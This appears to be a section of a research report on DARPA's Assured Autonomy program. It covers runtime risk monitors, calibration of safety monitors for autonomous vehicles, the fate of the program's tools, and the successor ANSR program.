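An unusual sonar image matters more when an obstacle is close. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combined monitor outputs with bow-tie diagrams, which engineers use to analyse hazards. These diagrams show threats on the left, loss of control in the middle and consequences on the right. Between them are barriers, such as emergency braking, that can stop one event from leading to the next.

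ReSonAte multiplies the rate of a threat by the probability that each barrier fails. In an invented example, a car comes up behind a slow vehicle twice a minute, the driving network fails to slow down in time in 10 per cent of cases, and the emergency brakes fail in 20 per cent of those. The estimated rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 collisions a minute. If a monitor detects that the camera is blurred, and the network fails half the time with blurred images, the estimate rises to 0.2. When the risk passes a set limit, the software can withdraw the matching claim in the assurance case and trigger a fallback, such as stopping the car or surfacing the underwater vehicle. This is close to what DARPA meant by a dynamic assurance case.

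The team estimated the barriers' success rates in simulation. For one barrier, they ran 300 scenes with a single type of threat. If control was lost in k of the n scenes with a given condition, such as a blurred camera, they estimated the barrier's chance of success in that condition as 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2). They assumed that barriers fail independently given the known conditions, so ReSonAte will underestimate the risk if two barriers share a hidden cause of failure.

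The main test ran a simulated car through 46 scenes with varying weather and camera faults, producing 608 results. The car crashed 0.829 times a minute on average, which gave the team plenty of collisions to compare with ReSonAte's estimates. Estimated and actual collision rates rose together, although ReSonAte overestimated the rate when its estimate exceeded one a minute. Its changing estimate fitted the results better than a constant rate, even though the team calculated that constant from the same collisions. The test shows less about a well-designed vehicle that rarely crashes, and Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling would seldom find such a vehicle's failures.

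They also measured the computing cost, on a desktop computer with a 16-core processor and four graphics cards.

| Software running | Time per cycle | Graphics memory in use | Graphics processor use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving network only | 0.024 s | 47.2% | 14.3% |
| Network and monitors | 0.217 s | 86.5% | 14.7% |
| Network, monitors and ReSonAte | 0.218 s | 87.0% | 16.1% |

The risk calculation itself took only 0.3 milliseconds. The monitors' overhead was about 3 per cent in processor use, 83 per cent in memory and 800 per cent in time, so they met Neema's phase-two target of 30 per cent only for processor use. Time is probably the most important measure here, because such systems often have deadlines of tens of milliseconds, as Hartsell and colleagues note.

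The underwater results were preliminary. The team estimated the barriers' success rates from 350 simulated scenarios with obstacles up to 10 metres across and random thruster failures. In the one run it then showed, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25 when a thruster's efficiency dropped to 60 per cent, then fell to 0.15 after the software redistributed work among the thrusters. The estimate moved in the right direction both times, but one run is not enough to establish whether 0.25 was accurate. The team was still validating the estimates when it published them.

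### Confidence in a proof's assumptions

The Pennsylvania team estimated the chance that a safety proof still applies, which is a narrower measure than overall risk. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) started with a verified controller and listed the assumptions behind its proof. They built a monitor for each assumption, adjusted its confidence values to match how often the assumption held, and combined the values to produce the estimate.

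Their underwater test came from an Assured Autonomy challenge problem. The vehicle started 12 to 22 metres from a pipe, heading towards it. For the next 30 seconds it had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe, the range of its side-looking sonar, so it needed to turn sharply left. In a third of cases, on average, a fin jammed and limited the turn.

The proof assumed that the vehicle's position and heading were within the region where verification had succeeded, and that its behaviour matched the model. If the monitors' confidences in these assumptions were 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest way to combine them would be to multiply them, giving 0.72. The team tested the monitors on 194 simulated runs, with 3,880 predictions in total.

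| Monitor | Ability to separate safe from unsafe | Average calibration error | Worst overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and heading only | 0.796 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Match with the model only | 0.659 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product of the two | 0.821 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Product squared | 0.821 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.829 | 0.079 | 0.143 |

The first measure is the chance that a monitor scores a safe moment higher than an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. Calibration error is the gap between the stated confidence and how often the vehicle stayed safe. The product of the monitors was only slightly better than the position monitor on the first two measures, but it was more clearly better at avoiding overconfidence. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence on average but more than doubled the calibration error, which would mean more false alarms.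 Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning, not as the final judgment on safety.

They also proved that the average calibration error is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. The first term is the chance that the real vehicle stays safe while behaving in a way the model does not cover. The second is the chance that the modelled vehicle stays safe although the assumptions have failed, and the third is the combined monitor's own error. When the combined confidence is a product, the supporting calculation covers only two assumptions and requires them to be independent given that confidence. They were roughly independent in the simulations. The team calibrated and tested the monitors on runs with the same mix of faults, so the measured errors may not hold for a vehicle with a different mix.

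### Ground vehicles

DARPA's program-wide accounts give no comparable figures for the military ground vehicle. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists land vehicles as one of the program's three platform types but gives no test results, and Scherlis showed only the underwater vehicle. Any later measurements of overhead, system size or number of trials would have to come from HRL or the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center.

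Vanderbilt University demonstrated pipeline following and obstacle avoidance with a small ground robot that moves much like an underwater vehicle. On DeepNNCar, a small remote-controlled car, its researchers blended the steering network's commands with a safety controller's instead of switching abruptly between them. Driving at about 0.4 metres a second, the car left its indoor track 60 per cent less often than with the network alone. The test used real hardware, but its conditions were far from those of a military vehicle on rough ground.

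Karsai also shows a run-time check on an F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racer steered by a network directly from camera images. The software takes the network's latest command, assumes it will stay the same for a short period, and calculates everywhere the car could go in that time. If any of those positions overlaps an obstacle, a backup controller takes over. The check requires an accurate model of how the car moves but, like the Collins design for aircraft, does not require the network to be correct.

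Galois describes plans for a more general three-part framework, to be developed with Purdue, Oregon State and Rice universities and the University of Texas at Austin. The first part would train networks to be provably correct, using abstract interpretation, which calculates with whole ranges of values at once. The second would generate tests by combining actual runs with symbolic analysis, to cover as much of the system's behaviour as possible. The third would use Copilot, a language Galois created with NASA, to write monitors that detect expected failures and recover from them. Galois reports no test results for these plans.

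## How the program ended and where its tools went

Assured Autonomy has no clear public end date, but records from 2022 narrow it down. The program was planned to finish in spring 2022, and Vanderbilt's project ended on schedule that April. A 9 May listing by the Pentagon's test office names William Martin, not Neema, as project lead. DARPA still described Assured Autonomy as "ongoing" on 1 June in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), its call for proposals for a successor program. Assured Autonomy therefore ran roughly to the end of its planned period, and perhaps past it.

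Neema stayed at DARPA until September 2022, according to an agency speaker biography, and was scheduled to speak for ten minutes about Assured Autonomy at a DARPA event on 4 October. The biography lists ANSR among the programs Neema managed, which may be why Martin was leading Assured Autonomy by May. According to the biography, Neema had also been a professor at Vanderbilt, one of the funded teams, since August 2020. Universities often lend staff to DARPA, and the biography does not cover how the agency handled the two-year overlap.

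The plan also called for a capstone demonstration, but DARPA's program page does not describe one or report closing results. Public searches found no final technical reports from the performers, although they would miss any with restricted distribution. The evidence about the last two years therefore comes mostly from conference papers and slides, in which the teams chose what to present.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.7 million for fiscal year 2018, $17.52 million for 2019 and a request for $25.55 million for 2020. DARPA attributed the increase to faster development and tests on several vehicles. The three figures add up to nearly $59 million, but they don't give the program's total cost, because the 2020 figure is only a request and the program still had about a year and a half to run after that. Later spending and accomplishments should appear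 in DARPA's budget books for fiscal years 2021 to 2024.

DARPA's plans for 2020 included checking how sensitive the tools were to their modelling assumptions. This would matter for results like Vanderbilt's obstacle proofs, which relied on a simplified model of the vehicle.

### DARPA's list of achievements

The nearest thing to a closing statement is *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, number AD1167570 in the Pentagon's technical archive. The archive record has no date, but the charts are probably from 2021 or the first half of 2022. They mention a tool platform that was online by August 2021 and a planned release through the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon absorbed into another office in 2022.

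According to the abstract, the program was developing an assurance architecture and a toolbox, and had established a community of researchers and practitioners. The abstract also lists AI safety workshops, a neural network verification competition, publications at leading conferences and international collaborations. All of this is useful to a research field, but the abstract describes activities and gives no figure for how much safer any vehicle became. According to its opening, challenges remain for safety-critical use.

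Some other DARPA programs had more concrete results to show by then. In the October 2021 slides that showed Northrop Grumman's underwater vehicle, Scherlis credited a software security program with finding five critical vulnerabilities in Adobe products that affected more than a billion devices. An electronic documents program had 50 corrections accepted into the international PDF standard. The Assured Autonomy slide has a goal, a diagram and pictures, but lists no accomplishments. This contrast is only suggestive, because the talk was about software supply chains and the slide for another AI program lists no accomplishments either.

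### What became of the tools

DARPA had promised publicly available tools, and it kept at least part of that promise through the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. In August 2021 the portal was a controlled-access website built on CPS-VO, an online platform for researchers in cyber-physical systems. Visitors could search for tools by category, and "design studios" combined tools with documentation, video demonstrations and examples. The platform could also store models, run the tools and generate reports, so newcomers could try a tool without first setting up its supporting software.

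The portal's entry for the Collins team was still online in May 2026. It presented the phase-one taxiing demonstration, with videos of the monitors intervening when the network had a simulated defect. The working page is only weak evidence that the software behind it is maintained or still runs, and the entry contains no figures for outside users.

Vanderbilt University has its own public site for the ALC toolchain, *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS*, which was online in August 2026. The site also presents a standalone package for the BlueROV2, the underwater vehicle in Vanderbilt's simulated fault studies. Vanderbilt describes the package as a complete, fault-tolerant autonomous system. The package extends two existing simulation packages, so it will keep working only as long as someone keeps it compatible with them. The site's highlighted talks are from 2020 and 2021.

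The planned release through JAIC would have put the toolbox on a platform for the Pentagon's own developers. DARPA's charts list the release only as planned, so they are not evidence that it happened. After the 2022 reorganisation, JAIC's successor would have had to take over the plan.

Verification tools have a clearer record of research use. Collins and Boeing, for example, used Marabou to analyse a collision-avoidance network. Vanderbilt's comparable tool, NNV, performs reachability analysis. In a verification competition, tools have to prove or disprove the same properties of the same networks within a time limit, so tools from different laboratories can be compared. The program's separate case studies do not allow this. A good ranking would still be weak evidence that an aircraft maker could use the tool, since the organisers choose problems that current tools have some chance of solving.

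AdvoCATE, NASA's software for building assurance cases, is more widely used, but it is not clearly a product of the program. Denney and Pai, who wrote SGT's taxiing studies with Asaadi, also work on AdvoCATE, according to Brat's *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, a slide deck from the close of a NASA project. In AdvoCATE, engineers enter a hazard, such as meeting a light aircraft in flight, and rate its severity and likelihood. They add controls, such as a system that detects and avoids other aircraft, and record the risk that remains. The software then connects these entries to a structured argument for safety.

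NASA has extended AdvoCATE to support "dynamic safety cases" for use during operations, which are close to the dynamic assurance case that DARPA wanted. Brat lists Boeing, the FAA and DARPA among the organisations the tool has reached. But he traces it to earlier NASA work and does not mention Assured Autonomy, so his account is evidence, at most, that people and ideas moved between the program and NASA's work on the tool. The tool is open source, but users have to contact NASA to get it.

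Brat reports that General Electric built AdaStress, another NASA tool, into its own testing software. The abstract of DARPA's charts names no adopter for the Assured Autonomy toolbox.

The taxiing task may have been taken up more widely than any of the tools. *AI/ML Assurance*, by Brat, Ellis and Brandt, lists taxiway centreline tracking as a case study in NASA's work for fiscal year 2023 and labels it a "DARPA use case". NASA's approach also resembles DARPA's. Engineers analyse the learned component, use monitors to keep it within safe limits, then build an argument for the whole system from contracts about each part.

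One method in the same slides, Prophecy, shows how a monitor might look inside a network. It searches a trained network for rules of this form:

∀x: σ(x) ⇒ P(F(x))

Here x is an input, F(x) is the network's output, σ is a pattern of activity among the network's inner nodes, and P is a property that the output should have. For a taxiing aircraft, an invented example is that whenever certain nodes are active, the estimated distance from the centreline is less than 2 metres. A rule like this is much simpler to analyse than the whole network, but it constrains only the estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the rule can hold while the aircraft leaves the runway.

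Boeing has also continued to work on automated taxiing. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that the company demonstrated experimental machine-learning systems for taxiing and runway safety with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, to work out what regulators should require of safety-related AI. Boeing ran the taxiing system on a Cessna Caravan, the type of aircraft it had used for the 2021 collision-avoidance flights. The shared task and aircraft type make a connection with the DARPA work plausible, but they don't establish that Boeing reused software or evidence from that work.

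Even if it did, a demonstration to help write rules is still research. No military or commercial vehicle in regular service is documented as relying on any of these tools.

### What the tools could not repair

In the ANSR call, DARPA credited Assured Autonomy with verification tools, monitors with recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases. It wrote that the verification tools could "comprehensively explore" a system's behaviour. That description is generous, because Berkeley's search and Vanderbilt's obstacle proofs covered a narrow range of conditions.

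DARPA was more candid in the call about two remaining problems. One was that the tools had become better at finding defects than engineers were at removing them. Engineers could repair a network only by retraining it, and DARPA acknowledged that retraining might not remove a defect or help the network handle new situations. Berkeley saw this kind of problem with TaxiNet, when further training on a known weakness made one version worse overall.

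DARPA's other complaint was that a safe vehicle may not finish its job. If the network is brittle, the monitors will keep triggering the fallback. Suppose a monitor interrupts a vehicle at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance of completing an hour without an interruption is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25 per cent. At an average of one interruption every ten hours, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Run-time assurance can keep both vehicles equally safe, but only the second is of much use. This seriously limits the Collins approach, which leaves the network's faults in place.

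Two days after the call, DARPA (2022) said that high levels of autonomy "still remain elusive" despite improvements in machine learning and assurance. It proposed changing the AI itself through ANSR, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Symbolic reasoning uses explicit rules, equations or programs that people can read and software can analyse.

The call outlines one possible way to train such a hybrid. A network learns from data as usual, but between updates the software searches for a combination of equations or small programs that reproduces the same data. It uses the result to reassess the network and repeats the cycle until the symbolic part stops changing. DARPA hypothesized that networks fail partly because they lack background knowledge and treat each input as unrelated to the last. For instance, a taxiing aircraft cannot jump three metres sideways between two camera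 frames, and a system containing its equations of motion could reject an estimate that implied such a jump. SGT's Bayesian model had already used the aircraft's previous position in a similar way, though as an outside check on TaxiNet.

DARPA cited two encouraging results, both for specific applications. One hybrid system learned a small, verifiable control program and avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. Another used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of where objects were, and in several cases its accuracy was 30 to 40 per cent above the baseline. In the call, DARPA also acknowledged that engineers had turned to learning because hand-written rules cope badly with raw sensor data and unforeseen situations. It gave the example of Cyc, a knowledge base with tens of millions of rules that is still inadequate for many real-world tasks.

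DARPA argued that the industry's trend towards ever larger models was "not sustainable", but developers have kept building them. It also made a narrower and stronger argument, that a military vehicle may have little training data and no access to a large data centre.

### The gap in engineering practice

Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) point out in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that better AI would not by itself tell an official buying a vehicle which evidence to ask for. Wigness worked at the US Army Research Laboratory and the other two at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth. The three credit Assured Autonomy with advancing formal methods and run-time monitoring, but argue that the remaining gaps will stay unclear unless researchers work out how such methods fit into the wider process of engineering a system. They make this assessment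 in their introduction and did not evaluate the program's results.

Ellis and colleagues' paper is a first attempt at the missing map, assigning techniques to a vehicle's development, acquisition, and upkeep in service. It also separates white-box techniques, which need a model of the system or its source code, from black-box techniques, which use only inputs and outputs. Ellis and colleagues consider white-box techniques better for single components and black-box techniques often better for whole systems.

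Marabou needs the network itself, so a buyer who receives only sealed software could not repeat the analysis. The buyer could still run simulated aircraft taxiing tests, but these would prove nothing about untested situations. A contract would have to settle early on who gets access to what. Ellis and colleagues also point out that no framework exists for comparing how thorough and effective the various assurance techniques are. Without one, a program office cannot easily decide whether to spend more on a Marabou proof, 4,000 simulated runs or a calibrated monitor.

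### Who continued under ANSR

In September 2023, DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* announced the teams for the new program, ANSR, with Alvaro Velasquez as manager. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program* reproduces the list. Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins (listed as Rockwell Collins) won work on both the new algorithms and the methods for assuring them. The fourth and last assurance team is SRI International, whose share of the funding is $5.4 million, according to SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*. Carnegie Mellon, HRL's partner on ground vehicles, joined the algorithm work. Boeing, Northrop Grumman, Pennsylvania, SGT, HRL and Galois are not on the list, though any of them could be a subcontractor.

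DARPA also changed who does the testing. According to its 2020 description of Assured Autonomy, the vehicle suppliers led that program's evaluation teams. For ANSR, DARPA assigned test and evaluation to the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and use-case development to the company Systems & Technology Research. This should avoid the double role that HRL had in the ground-vehicle work.

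The tests are also more ambitious. They start in gaming environments and end with a live exercise in which an autonomous vehicle must carry out a surveillance mission without help. The 2022 call sets the mission in a dense, fast-changing city and has the vehicle carry an "effects" payload, a military term that can include weapons, with a human supervising its release. In *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, Vanderbilt University researchers, who are working towards missions of this kind, caution that the expected advantages of neuro-symbolic AI "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples".
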